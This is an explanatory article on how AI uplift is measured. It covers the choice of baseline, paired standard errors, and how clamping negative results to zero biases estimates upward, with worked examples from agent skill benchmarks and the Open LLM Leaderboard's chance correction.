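# Measuring AI uplift: the choice of baseline, the cutting of negative results to zero, and errors in the baseline

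## What uplift is and what it is measured against

Uplift is the amount that an AI system, or a tool the system can use, adds to performance on a task. Evaluators usually record a score with the system or tool, record or assume a score without it, and report the difference in percentage points. Companies use these differences to decide whether an add-on is worth its cost and to judge whether a new model would make it easier to build a weapon. The score without the system or tool is the baseline, and evaluators nearly always have more than one possible baseline to choose from.

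In a hypothetical test of multiple-choice questions with four options each, an AI model with a search tool gets 62% right. The same model without the tool gets 48%, people with only the internet get 35%, and random guessing gets 25%. The uplift can correctly be given as 14, 27 or 37 points, depending on which of the lower scores is the baseline. A team deciding whether to pay for the search tool needs the 14-point figure. Someone who wants to know how far the system outdoes people with a browser needs the 27-point figure. The 37-point difference from random guessing is mostly useful for checking that a score reflects any knowledge. A vendor who quoted it to the team considering the search tool would overstate the tool's contribution by a factor of more than two and a half.

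Evaluators first have to settle which baseline an uplift figure uses. They also have to decide whether to report a negative difference as negative or as zero. Any error in the baseline changes the uplift figure. Suppose the people in the example were tired, and rested people would have scored 41%. The baseline is then 6 points too low, and 6 of the 27 points credited to the system come from fatigue. If the study had picked unusually skilled people instead, the baseline would have been too high and the system's uplift would have been understated.

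### Scores, arms and formulas

A score is the number the grader returns, on a scale with a known maximum. In the example, it is the share of correct answers. The choice of scale can change the measured uplift. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) compares 1,946 pairs of agent runs that differ only in whether the agent had a skill, which is a folder of instructions and scripts it can open as needed. In 879 of the pairs, the agent failed both times, so the uplift on a pass/fail scale is exactly zero. On a checklist with partial credit, 20.9% of those 879 pairs improved by more than 0.10 with the skill and 18.7% got worse by more than 0.10, against test–retest noise of 0.037.

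An arm is one of the conditions being compared. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the same 87 tasks in two arms, one with only the task instruction and one with a set of curated skills as well. On three of their set-ups, they added an arm in which the agent first wrote its own skills. They kept the working environment and the grading tests the same in every arm, so they could attribute the difference in results to the skills.

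Write *s* for the score with the system or tool, *b* for the baseline and *m* for the highest possible score. Then:

- uplift = *s* − *b*
- uplift ratio = *s* / *b*
- normalised gain = (*s* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*)
- uplift clamped at zero = max(0, *s* − *b*)

For the example, where *s* is 62% and *m* is 100%, these come to:

| Baseline | Baseline score | Uplift | Uplift ratio | Normalised gain | Clamped uplift |
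|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model without the search tool | 48% | +14 points | 1.29 | 27% | 14 points |
| People with only the internet | 35% | +27 points | 1.77 | 42% | 27 points |
| Random guessing | 25% | +37 points | 2.48 | 49% | 37 points |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing what people achieve with the AI by what they achieve alone, and using this ratio as the main measure of how much a model helps people do harm. The paper favours the ratio because it has no units, so a task scored by accuracy can be compared with one scored by speed. When nobody in the unaided arm succeeds, the baseline is zero and the ratio is infinite. The paper accepts this and treats infinity as a sign of a newly acquired ability, but in a small trial a single lucky success in the unaided arm would make the ratio finite. On a test scored in percent, the baseline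 also limits how high the ratio can go. With a baseline of 35%, no system can exceed 2.86. The paper suggests planning trials around the smallest effect of safety concern and gives a ratio of 5 as an example, which is out of reach on such a test whenever unaided people score above 20%.

Normalised gain comes from physics teaching. In *Interactive-engagement vs traditional methods* (1998), Hake used it to compare 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students in total. Hake divided each course's average gain between a first and a final test by the largest gain possible, so that classes starting from different levels could be compared. Li and colleagues apply the same formula to agents. They tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, which is the software that runs the model as an agent and gives it files and tools. Across these combinations, curated skills raised the average pass rate from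 33.9% to 50.5%, an uplift of 16.6 points and a mean normalised gain of 25.5%.

Which model appears to have gained more can depend on the formula. In the same harness, GPT-5.5 went from 51.5% to 67.3% with skills, and MiniMax M2.7 went from 18.1% to 34.9%. The uplifts are nearly equal, at 15.8 and 16.8 points. MiniMax is far ahead by ratio, 1.93 to 1.31, but GPT-5.5 is far ahead by normalised gain, 32.6% to 20.5%. An evaluator cannot settle this from the runs alone. For the same gain in points, a lower baseline gives a higher ratio but a lower normalised gain, so reporting either measure without the two underlying scores favours one model over the other.

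Normalised gain also has an upper limit of 100% but no lower limit. A fall of 14 points from a baseline of 48% gives −27%, and the same fall from a baseline of 90% gives −140%. The formula divides by zero when the baseline is 100%.

Clamping does not change the figures in the table, because all of them are positive. It can change the result when the evaluator calculates uplift separately for each type of task. Suppose half the tasks are factual look-ups, where the search tool raises the model's score from 50% to 84%, and the other half are logic puzzles, where search results distract the model and its score drops from 46% to 40%. The overall scores are still 48% without search and 62% with it. The uplifts for the two halves are +34 and −6 points, which average 14. If the evaluator clamps each half before averaging, the −6 becomes 0 and the average becomes 17, an upward bias of 3 points.

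Studies do find losses like the −6. Li and colleagues found that when agents wrote their own skills, they scored 8.1 to 11.5 points below the baseline on all three set-ups. A report that cut these losses to zero would have shown no effect. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), which tests 98 skills on software engineering, finds an average change of only +0.34 points when losses are counted as negative. It classes four skills as clearly helpful and two as harmful.

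The baseline also limits whether measured uplift can be positive or negative. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed public SkillsBench runs in 1,421 cells, each covering one configuration on one task. In 823 cells, the agent failed every run without the skill, so no loss was possible. In another 259, it passed every run without the skill, so no gain was possible. Negative results may therefore be rare only because most baselines were already at zero.

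### The main families of baseline

**Chance.** The chance baseline is the score from random guessing or an empty answer. On a four-option test, it can be calculated without an experiment by assuming that a guesser picks each option equally often. If a test-taker knows the answers to some share of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest, normalised gain gives that share, which is 49% in the example. This is only approximate, because real test-takers can often rule out one or two options.

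One baseline is **the same model without the tool**. Comparing against it removes the model's own ability from the result and leaves what the tool added. It can be hard to decide what to remove, because some harnesses come with built-in skills, which Li and colleagues count as part of the harness. Zhang and Long report a check of start-up prompts from one such harness, OpenHands, in which four of the six prompts from "no-skill" runs still listed 48 built-in skills. A score from such a run is a fair baseline for measuring what the task's own skills add to this harness, but a poor one for measuring what skills add to a bare model.

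**People without the model.** The no-model baseline is what people manage without the AI, normally with access to a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing at least three arms, which are people with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The running example shows why the AI alone needs its own arm. The 62% is the AI's score working alone, so the 27-point gap is the difference between the AI and people, not the amount by which the AI improves people's scores. If people with the system score 58%, their uplift over people with only the internet is 23 points. Vaccaro and colleagues would also divide the 58% by the better of the two solo scores, which gives a "synergy ratio" of 58/62, or 0.94. Access to the system helps these people a great deal, but they would score higher still if they copied its answers.

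Studies differ in what the unaided group may use. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers with experience of such trials and heard of control groups with basic internet search, other software, or access to human experts. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures it against autocomplete whether or not its authors mention that. Paskov and colleagues use *control condition* for the comparison group inside one study and *baseline* for the reference point used to compare results across studies or over time. Li and colleagues call the no-skills score a baseline, but by these definitions it would be a control condition. The looser use is common and does little harm as long as the author names the score.

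**An earlier or already available model** can also be the baseline. A developer may care only about what a release changes. If last year's version of the system scored 57% on the example tasks, the new one adds 5 points. If anyone can download a free model that scores 60%, the release adds 2. This is arguably the right way to measure the marginal effect of one release decision, but the baseline rises with every release. Six releases that each add 5 points add 30 in total, but no single comparison shows more than 5. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this the "boiling frog" problem.

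**The tools of a fixed past year.** Freezing the baseline solves that problem. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) compares the help a model gives a novice in creating biological or chemical threats to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before the public had ChatGPT. For AI research, it uses the 2024 baseline of OpenAI's own researchers. The company is now rewriting the document, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so those years may change. A frozen baseline also gets harder to measure over time. Participants denied a chatbot in a 2026 experiment still have what they have learned from chatbots since 2022, and many search engines now put AI-written answers above the links.

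### The dispute over the word

Researchers use "uplift" in two senses. The first is a change in what people can do. Paskov and colleagues define a human uplift study as one that measures how access to an AI system changes human performance, using a randomised controlled trial (an experiment that assigns people to groups by lot) or a similar method. The second is a change in the AI's own score, with no people in the experiment. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026), which studies models with components that an operator can switch on or off, reports a "capability uplift" of 5 points because a model got 61% of a set of tool-calling tasks right with its private components and 56% without them. That result does not show whether a person with access to the model would get more done.

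People who work on AI policy use "uplift" in different ways, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects. The research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and real-world harm. Anthropic also uses it mainly for weapons risks, without a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely uses the word, but has used it to mean the change from one model version to the next. In statistics, "uplift modelling" is an unrelated technique for estimating which individuals will respond most to a treatment such as an advertisement.

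The same work avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies improvement, whereas AI access can also leave performance unchanged or make it worse. Its authors think a directional name biases how researchers design, analyse and report their studies. They prefer "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero, and want study titles to specify the system, outcome, population and comparison. Paskov and colleagues agree that "human uplift study" is a misnomer, since some of these trials find no increase, but they keep the term because the field has settled on it.

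The claim that the label "uplift" biases studies rests on wording, and nobody seems to have tested it. The worry is still reasonable, because a team that expects a gain may well read a negative result as noise and never look into it. However, "treatment effect" does not cover every case. It fits a comparison of two arms, with and without something, but not the 37 points over random guessing, where no one received or went without a treatment. For comparisons between arms, an uplift that keeps its sign carries the same information as a treatment effect, and the choice of word matters much less than whether a loss of 6 points is reported as −6.

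## What subtraction and clamping do to an estimate

Part of any measured uplift is due to chance. A loss of 6 points may mean that the tool does harm, or only that the model missed a few questions it usually gets right. Evaluators can calculate the likely size of this chance variation, and use the same calculation to see how replacing negative results with zero distorts the estimate.

### Random error in a difference

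Suppose a system has probability *p* of passing each item on a test. The result on one item has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of *p*(1 − *p*). The average over *n* independent items has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of this is the standard error, the typical size of the random error in a score. For a system that passes about half of 100 items, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

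Let *s* again be the score with the tool and *b* the baseline. The variance of the uplift is:

Var(*s* − *b*) = Var(*s*) + Var(*b*) − 2 Cov(*s*, *b*)

The last term contains the covariance, which is positive when the two scores tend to be too high or too low together. If the two arms use separate sets of questions, the covariance is zero and the two variances add. In that case, two scores near 50% on 100 items each have a standard error of 5 points, so the standard error of the uplift is √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured uplift of 10 points would have an interval from −4 to +24. A chance baseline that the evaluator calculates has no random error, so uplift over chance would have a standard error of 5 points.

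Evaluators can usually reduce the standard error by giving both arms the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends calculating it from the differences between the arms on each question. Hard questions tend to be hard in both arms, which makes the covariance positive and the standard error smaller. If the results in the two arms have a correlation of *r*, the standard error falls from 7.1 points to 5 × √(2(1 − *r*)), which is 5.0 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 3.2 points for 0.8.

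If the model in the running example, which scores 48% without a search tool and 62% with it, took a 100-question test, the 14-point uplift could come from 20 questions it got right only with the tool and 6 it got right only without it. The per-question differences would then have a variance of 0.26 − 0.14² = 0.24, so the standard error would be 4.9 points and the 95% interval would run from about 4 to 24. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval from about 0 to 28.

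Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates how large a difference between two models must be to be significant at the usual 5% level on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. For two models scoring near 50%, the difference must be 11 points if the analysis ignores the pairing and 8 points if it uses it. Using the pairing and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points, because much of the noise comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. Wang calls this prediction noise. The rest is data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning the same questions doesn't reduce data noise, and the spread of the total scores across runs measures only prediction noise.

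Questions that come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test. For studies with more than two arms, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to several models.

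### One baseline for all systems, or one for each

Say two systems score *A* and *B*, and the evaluator subtracts the same measured baseline from both. The difference between their uplifts is:

(*A* − *b*) − (*B* − *b*) = *A* − *B*

Subtracting the same baseline from two systems' scores leaves the difference between them unchanged, so an error in the baseline doesn't affect the comparison. In the earlier example of the tired test-takers, the baseline was 6 points too low, which would raise every system's uplift by 6 points and leave the ranking the same. Rankings by uplift ratio or normalised gain would not change either, because both measures rise with the score when the baseline is fixed. The error does matter when a developer makes a claim about the size of the uplift, such as that a system adds at least 25 points over people with the internet. The measured uplift would be 27 points against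 the tired group, which meets the claim, but only 21 against a rested group.

A shared baseline also makes the results depend on each other. Nine systems beating the same baseline is much weaker evidence than nine wins over separate baselines, because the one baseline may have scored low by chance. It is therefore worth measuring a shared baseline more carefully than any single system. If all runs are equally noisy and the total number is fixed, comparisons are most precise when the baseline gets √*k* times as many runs as each of the *k* systems, or three times as many for nine systems.

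Finding which model gains most from a tool requires a separate no-tool baseline for each model, and the errors in those baselines do not cancel when the uplifts are compared. Suppose the tool truly adds 14 points to one model's score and 12 to another's. If the second model's baseline is measured 3 points too low, its uplift appears to be 15 points and it wrongly ranks first. Errors of that size are common. If the four scores have independent errors, each with a standard error of 5 points, the difference between the two uplifts has a standard error of 10 points.

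### Why clamping raises the average

When the true uplift is near zero, chance puts about as many estimates below the true value as above it. Clamping raises the negative estimates to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the average of the clamped estimates is too high.

To find out by how much, let *u* be the true uplift and σ the standard error of its estimate, and suppose the estimates follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Write the estimate as *u* + σ*Z*, where *Z* is a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate is positive when *Z* is greater than −*u*/σ, and everything below that point counts as zero. The average clamped value is therefore:

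∫ (*u* + σ*z*) φ(*z*) d*z*, from −*u*/σ to infinity, = *u*·Φ(*u*/σ) + σ·φ(*u*/σ)

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under it to the left of that point. The first term is the true uplift times the probability that the estimate is positive. The second term follows because the integral of *z*·φ(*z*) from any point upwards equals φ at that point. Engineers use the same formula to choose which design to test next, counting only improvements on the best design so far. *Derivation of Closed Form of Expected Improvement for Gaussian Process* (2024) goes through the integral line by line.

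If the true uplift is zero, the first term vanishes and the second is σ·φ(0), or about 0.4σ. With the standard error of 7.1 points above, clamping produces an average estimate of 2.8 points for a tool that has no effect. The table uses the same standard error for other values of the true uplift.

| True uplift | Average signed estimate | Average clamped estimate | Bias from clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
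| −10 points | −10 | 0.3 | +10.3 |
| −5 points | −5 | 1.0 | +6.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| +5 points | +5 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| +10 points | +10 | 10.3 | +0.3 |

Most of the bias in the first two rows comes from setting a real loss to zero, while all of the bias in the other three comes from noise. Halving the standard error also halves the bias when the true uplift is zero, which is another reason to pair the questions.

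If the true value cannot be negative, clamping a negative estimate to zero always brings it closer to the truth, so clamping is the better choice for anyone who needs a single best guess from one experiment. But averaging many clamped estimates biases the result upward, because clamping raises some estimates and lowers none.

Okada (2016), in *Negative estimate of variance-accounted-for effect size*, studied estimates of the share of variation in an outcome that a factor explains. The true share cannot be below zero, but the usual bias-corrected estimates can. Okada simulated a million experiments for each of 18 set-ups. When the true share was 1% and each experiment had 20 participants, 55% of the estimates were negative, and setting them to zero raised the average to almost six times the true value. With 80 participants, the average was still 1.9 times the true value. Okada recommends reporting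 negative estimates as they are because later studies will average them. The case for doing so is stronger for uplift, because a tool can make performance worse, so a negative estimate may be correct.

Some researchers clamp negative estimates to zero but also publish the unclamped results, which at least lets readers see whether the choice matters. *Individual repeatability of avian migration phenology*, which combines earlier studies of when individual birds migrate, set 13 negative estimates to zero for its main analysis and gave the results with the negative values in a supplement.

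### Clamping the total or clamping every task

Clamping each task's uplift estimate before averaging can add much more bias than clamping the average. Suppose a benchmark has *T* tasks, each with an uplift estimate whose standard error is σ. The average over all tasks has a standard error of σ/√*T*. If the true uplift is zero on every task, clamping the average gives a bias of about 0.4σ/√*T*, which shrinks as the benchmark grows. Clamping every task first gives a bias of about 0.4σ regardless of the number of tasks, so with 100 tasks the bias is ten times as large.

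Agent benchmarks often have only a few runs per task, so σ is large. Consider a task that an agent passes 70% of the time with or without the tool, with three runs per arm. In each arm, the chances of 0, 1, 2 and 3 passes are 2.7%, 18.9%, 44.1% and 34.3%. Multiplying these out, the arm with the tool has one more pass than the other in 24.0% of cases, two more in 7.7% and three more in 0.9%. Losses of each size are equally common, so the signed uplift averages zero. If the evaluator clamps each task, the losses vanish and the average is:

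0.240 × 33.3 + 0.077 × 66.7 + 0.009 × 100 = 14.0 points

So the report shows 14 points of uplift for a tool that does nothing. The normal formula gives 14.9, which is close for only three runs. With 100 tasks like this one, clamping once, after averaging, would give a bias of about 1.5 points. Adding tasks does not reduce the 14 points, but adding runs reduces it slowly, with four times as many runs per arm halving the bias. With a single run per arm, the bias is 21 points.

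The bias also depends on the pass rate. With three runs per arm, it is 15.6 points at a pass rate of 50%, 7.5 points at 90%, and zero for tasks the agent always passes or always fails. Clamping every task therefore favours models with middling pass rates in comparisons of how much models gain. Clamping scores below chance, as some leaderboards do, biases them in the same way.

Clamping each task's uplift at zero also lets an error in a shared baseline change how systems rank. Suppose one system scores 52% on both of two tasks, and another scores 70% on the first and 30% on the second. The first system's average score is 2 points higher, so its average signed uplift is also 2 points higher, whatever the shared baseline is. If the baseline is 40% on both tasks, the first system's clamped uplift averages 12 points and the second's averages 15, because the second system's 10-point loss on the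 second task is counted as zero. If the baseline is 30% on both tasks, the averages are 22 and 20, so a 10-point error in the baseline would reverse the ranking.

### Floors, ceilings and lucky baselines

A score cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, so a tool that gives terrible advice on a task the agent always fails looks harmless. The share of negative results across all tasks therefore understates how often a tool does harm on the tasks where harm could show. In the public SkillsBench runs, Zhang and Long found losses in 11.9% of all cells but in 28% of the cells where a loss was possible.

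The scoring scale affects how many tasks score zero. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) found that skills raised the share of requirements that agents met by 5.1 to 7.4 points. When a task counted only if the agent met all its requirements, the uplift was 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The weaker model probably still missed at least one requirement on most tasks, so much of its improvement didn't turn failures into passes.

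A baseline of 0 or 100% can also occur by chance. The agent from the earlier example, which passes 70% of the time in both arms, averages 70% with the tool whatever happened in its three baseline runs, so its average uplift depends entirely on chance in those runs.

| Passes in the three baseline runs | How often | Average measured uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | +70 points |
| 1 | 18.9% | +37 points |
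| 2 | 44.1% | +3 points |
| 3 | 34.3% | −30 points |

All the tasks are equally hard and the tool does nothing, but sorting the tasks by their measured baseline would make the tool seem to help on hard tasks and harm on easy ones. This effect is called regression to the mean. An unusually good or bad first result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if nothing has changed.

The algebra is short. Let *e* be the random error in the measured baseline. The baseline contains +*e*, and the uplift, which is *s* − *b*, contains −*e*. If the errors in the two arms are independent and the true uplift has nothing to do with the true baseline, then:

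Cov(*b*, *s* − *b*) = −Var(*e*)

Measured uplift falls as the measured baseline rises, even if the tool helps equally on every task. The slope is −Var(*e*) divided by the total variance of the measured baselines, where *e* is the error in the measured baseline. If the true baselines have a standard deviation of 10 points across tasks and each measurement has a standard error of 5, the slope is −25/125, or −0.2. Tasks with measured baselines 10 points higher would then show 2 points less uplift because of measurement error. If tasks did not differ, noise alone would produce a correlation of −0.71 between baseline and uplift.

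This makes it risky to conclude from one set of runs that a tool helps weak models more than strong ones, or hard tasks more than easy ones. Researchers can reduce the problem by sorting tasks with some of the baseline runs and measuring uplift with others, so that the same error does not affect both. When Zhang and Long selected cells with baselines of at least 80%, the average uplift was −16.1 points on the runs used for selection and −0.5 on runs they had held back. A real relation between baseline and uplift can remain after this correction, because tasks near the ceiling have less room for gains.

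### Normalised gain near the ceiling

Normalised gain, (*s* − *b*) / (*m* − *b*), is meant to correct for the limited room for improvement above a high baseline. When that room is small, dividing by it magnifies losses, so a fall from 90% to 80% with a maximum of 100% gives −10/10, or −1.

One value like that can outweigh a large improvement elsewhere. If one task falls from 90% to 80% and another rises from 20% to 60%, the normalised gains are −1 and +0.5, and their average is −0.25. Yet the average score rose from 55% to 70%, a normalised gain of 15/45, or +0.33. Physics teachers also distinguish the average of gains (here −0.25) from the gain of averages (+0.33). *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) points out that the gap between them shows whether students with low or high starting scores gained more. The gain of averages is safer for judging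 whether a tool helped overall.

The value of −1 has a sensible meaning. One minus the normalised gain is (*m* − *s*) / (*m* − *b*), the new error rate divided by the old one. A fall from 90% to 80% doubles the errors, and for some purposes this is what a user needs to know. But the estimate is very noisy, because its denominator is small and uncertain. With 100 independent questions in each arm, the standard error of that −1 is about 0.7, compared with about 0.15 for the normalised gain of −0.2 produced by a fall from 50% to 40%.

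*Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* also reports an alternative called normalised change, which divides losses by the baseline instead of by the gap between the baseline and 100%. The fall from 90% to 80% then becomes −0.11. No loss can go below −1 on this measure, but a doubling of errors looks minor.

Researchers also disagree about whether normalised gain favours those who start high. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) argues that normalised gain overcorrects for the ceiling, which puts students with low starting scores at a disadvantage, and that Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores, is preferable. Others attribute the link between starting score and gain to differences in reasoning ability that the analysis had left out. These explanations may be easier to separate in experiments with AI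 agents than in classrooms, since an evaluator can run the same agent on the same task as often as the budget allows.

### The option to decline a harmful tool

The best argument for clamping is that users can choose whether to use a tool. Someone who knows a tool would lower their score on a task can do the task without it, so they get the higher of *s* and *b*. The tool therefore adds max(0, *s* − *b*), which is the clamped uplift.

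In the running example, the search tool raises scores by 34 points on look-ups and lowers them by 6 on puzzles. A user who turns it off for puzzles scores 65% on average, instead of the 62% they would score by leaving it on. For this user, the clamped figure of 17 points is correct.

The clamped average of 17 points is correct only if the user can tell beforehand where the tool does harm. Suppose half the questions are look-ups and half are puzzles, and the user recognises each type correctly with probability *q*. They gain 34*q* points on look-ups and lose 6(1 − *q*) on puzzles, for an average gain of 20*q* − 3. With perfect recognition, this is 17. At 85% it is 14, the same as always using the tool, and at 50% it is 7. Someone who misjudges more than 15% of the questions would do better to always use the tool.

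Zhang and Long tested whether past runs can supply this foresight. One of their rules uses the skill only for combinations of agent set-up and task where the arm with the skill scored higher. On the runs used to make that choice, the rule scored 5.2 points higher than always using the skill. When they shuffled the labels of the two arms, so that the skill could have no effect, the gain rose to 9.7 points. Shuffling makes the arms interchangeable, so 9.7 points is also the uplift that clamping every combination's result would produce from noise alone. On runs held back from the choice, the rule scored 1.6 points lower than always using the skill, partly because it excluded skills after ties and some of those skills were useful.

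In such tests, the same baseline runs determine both whether the rule skips the skill and what score it records when it does, so a lucky baseline inflates the result. If an agent passes 70% of the time with or without a skill, it will pass all three baseline runs about a third of the time. A rule that skips the skill after three passes then records a score of 100%, although the agent's expected score is 70%. On average, the rule appears to gain about 10 points on that task, entirely through luck. Past losses don't necessarily show where the next one will occur, and Zhang and Long leave open whether a rule based on separate test runs could work. Their data come from at most three runs per arm.

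Marketers and doctors have worked on the same problem for longer. Sołtys and Jaroszewicz (2018), in *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling*, train models to pick out the people for whom an action raises the chance of success, because an advertisement puts some customers off buying and a treatment harms some patients. The researchers cannot check any single choice, since each person either receives the action or does not. An evaluator can run an AI agent on one task both ways, but a user with a new task, like a marketer, will see only one outcome. The difficulty is worse for someone who wants to build a weapon and gets wrong advice from a model, because they may not learn that they should have declined the help until the experiment fails.

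Evaluators who think users can decline an unhelpful tool can measure this directly by adding an arm in which the user or agent has the tool but may ignore it. They can then subtract the baseline from that arm's score and keep any negative result, so that the estimate includes wrong choices about using the tool as well as right ones. Many skill benchmarks already work partly like this, because the agent decides whether to open the skill. Evaluators who clamp these results assume a second, perfect choice on top of the imperfect one the agent made.

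### Signed estimates, shrinkage and one-sided bounds

The simplest alternative to clamping is to report a signed estimate with an interval. Miller suggests a table that gives each difference with its standard error, 95% interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores. In Miller's invented example, one model trails another by 3.1 points on HumanEval, with an interval from −7.2 to +1.0. A reader can see from this that the loss may well be noise and that a large gain is unlikely, but could not learn either from a clamped result of 0.

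Signed results also show developers where to look for faults. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) found negative uplift in 87 of 947 paired cases and used them as a list for review. Some came from unstable runs, including one where the arm with the skill produced no scored results. In others, the agent found the skill and then skipped its checks or gave a truncated answer. A skill's developer can fix the second kind of fault, but only if the report still shows the negative result.

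With only a few runs, a signed estimate for a single task can be far from the true uplift. Shrinkage reduces this error by pulling each estimate towards the average of all tasks, with noisier estimates pulled further. In the simplest version, the weight on a task's own result is τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across tasks and σ is the standard error of the task's estimate. With three runs per arm and pass rates near 70%, σ is about 37 points. If τ is 20 points and the average uplift is 15, the weight is 0.22. A measured loss of 67 points then becomes a loss of about 3, and a measured gain of 67 becomes a gain of about 26. Clamping would change the loss to 0 and leave the gain at 67.

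If all tasks have the same standard error, shrinkage does not change their average estimated uplift. It requires an estimate of τ, which is uncertain when there are few tasks. It can also hide a tool's disastrous result on one unusual task by pulling that result towards the rest. A careful report would include the raw estimates next to the shrunken ones. The method must also allow negative values, because assuming that every true uplift is positive reintroduces the bias of clamping.

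For a yes-or-no decision, a one-sided bound is often more useful than a best guess. Suppose a test measures an uplift of −3 points with a standard error of 7.1. The one-sided 95% bounds are −3 ± 1.645 × 7.1, or about −15 and +9 points. A company deciding whether to pay for the tool should look at the lower bound, which gives it little reason to buy. A safety team that has to rule out an uplift of 5 points should look at the upper bound, which is too high to rule that out.

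## Benchmarks scored against chance or a reference

Most benchmarks have no control group, so evaluators compare scores with a fixed point, such as the score expected from guessing or the result of a reference solution.

### Correction for guessing

Say a model answers 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. If it knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest, about a quarter of its guesses were right:

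0.60 = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), so *k* = (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.467

On this assumption, the model answered about 47 questions correctly without guessing and another 13 by luck. The formula is the normalised gain with chance as the baseline. An exam that deducts a third of a mark for each wrong answer gives the same result, because 60 − 40/3 is also 46.7.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, used this correction on the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which it launched in 2024. The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on six benchmarks. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets out the calculation:

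1. Subtract the chance baseline, which is one divided by the number of options.
2. If the raw score is below chance, record zero.
3. Otherwise, divide by the distance from chance to a perfect score and multiply by 100.

The general description on that page covers only the subtraction and rescaling, but the sample code also sets scores below the baseline to 0. The example is GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four answer options each, where a raw score of 0.60 becomes 46.67 and any score below 0.25 becomes 0.

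The correction changes how much each benchmark counts in the overall average. One raw point becomes 2 points on a two-option test and 1.33 on a four-option test, but stays at 1 on a maths test with free answers. Random error grows by the same factor. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that announced the new version, reports that the correction changed which benchmarks ranked as hardest. By raw averages, the two hardest were the top level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options. After the correction, GPQA replaced MMLU-Pro, because most models had scored close to chance on GPQA.

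The correction can also reorder models in an average over several benchmarks, and sometimes the clamping alone decides the order. The launch post has an invented example with two models, one free-answer test and one two-option test. Worked through with and without clamping, it gives:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Free-answer test | 0 | 10 |
| Two-option test, raw | 52 | 40 |
| Raw average | 26 | 25 |
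| Two-option test, corrected | 4 | −20 |
| Average with the negative score kept | 2 | −5 |
| Average with the negative score clamped | 2 | 5 |

Hugging Face prefers the last row because it considers both models to be guessing on the two-option test and 40 to be "an unlucky random score". How plausible that is depends on the number of questions. A guesser scores 40% or less about 3% of the time on a 100-question test, but only about 0.1% of the time on a 250-question test. On the longer test, bad luck is a poor explanation, and an evaluator should look for a fault such as swapped answer labels, or for questions that mislead the model. The leaderboard shows the score as zero, so readers can't tell that it was below chance.

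Hugging Face also set negative scores to zero for individual subtasks before averaging them. MuSR, a test of reasoning over long stories, has three subtasks with two, five and three answer options. A model that scores 60%, 15% and 30% on them has chance-corrected scores of 20, −6 and −5, which average 3. The leaderboard's rule changes these to 20, 0 and 0, which average 7.

Hugging Face has since closed the leaderboard. Its evaluation team now encourages other people to build their own, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*.

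### The wrong number of options

Hugging Face set the chance baseline for MMLU-Pro at 10% because it assumed that every question had ten options. In *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, a post on the leaderboard's forum, the user ekurtic pointed out that only 83% of the questions have ten options, while the other 17% have between three and nine. Guessing is more likely to succeed on questions with fewer options, so the true chance baseline is above 10%.

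The chance score depends on how many options the shorter questions have. It would be 10.2% if they all had nine and 14.0% if they all had three. The table is based on an assumed six options, which puts chance at 11.1%.

| Raw score | Corrected with chance at 10% | Corrected with chance at 11.1% | Undue credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% (guessing) | 1.3 | 0 | +1.3 |
| 50% | 44.4 | 43.7 | +0.7 |
| 80% | 77.8 | 77.5 | +0.3 |
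| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Every model short of a perfect score gets some undue credit, even one that guesses at random, and weak models get the most. In general, for a score *s* above both the assumed baseline *b*′ and the true baseline *b*, the undue credit is (1 − *s*) × (1/(1 − *b*) − 1/(1 − *b*′)), with all scores as fractions of the maximum. The order of the models on MMLU-Pro stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink by about 1%.

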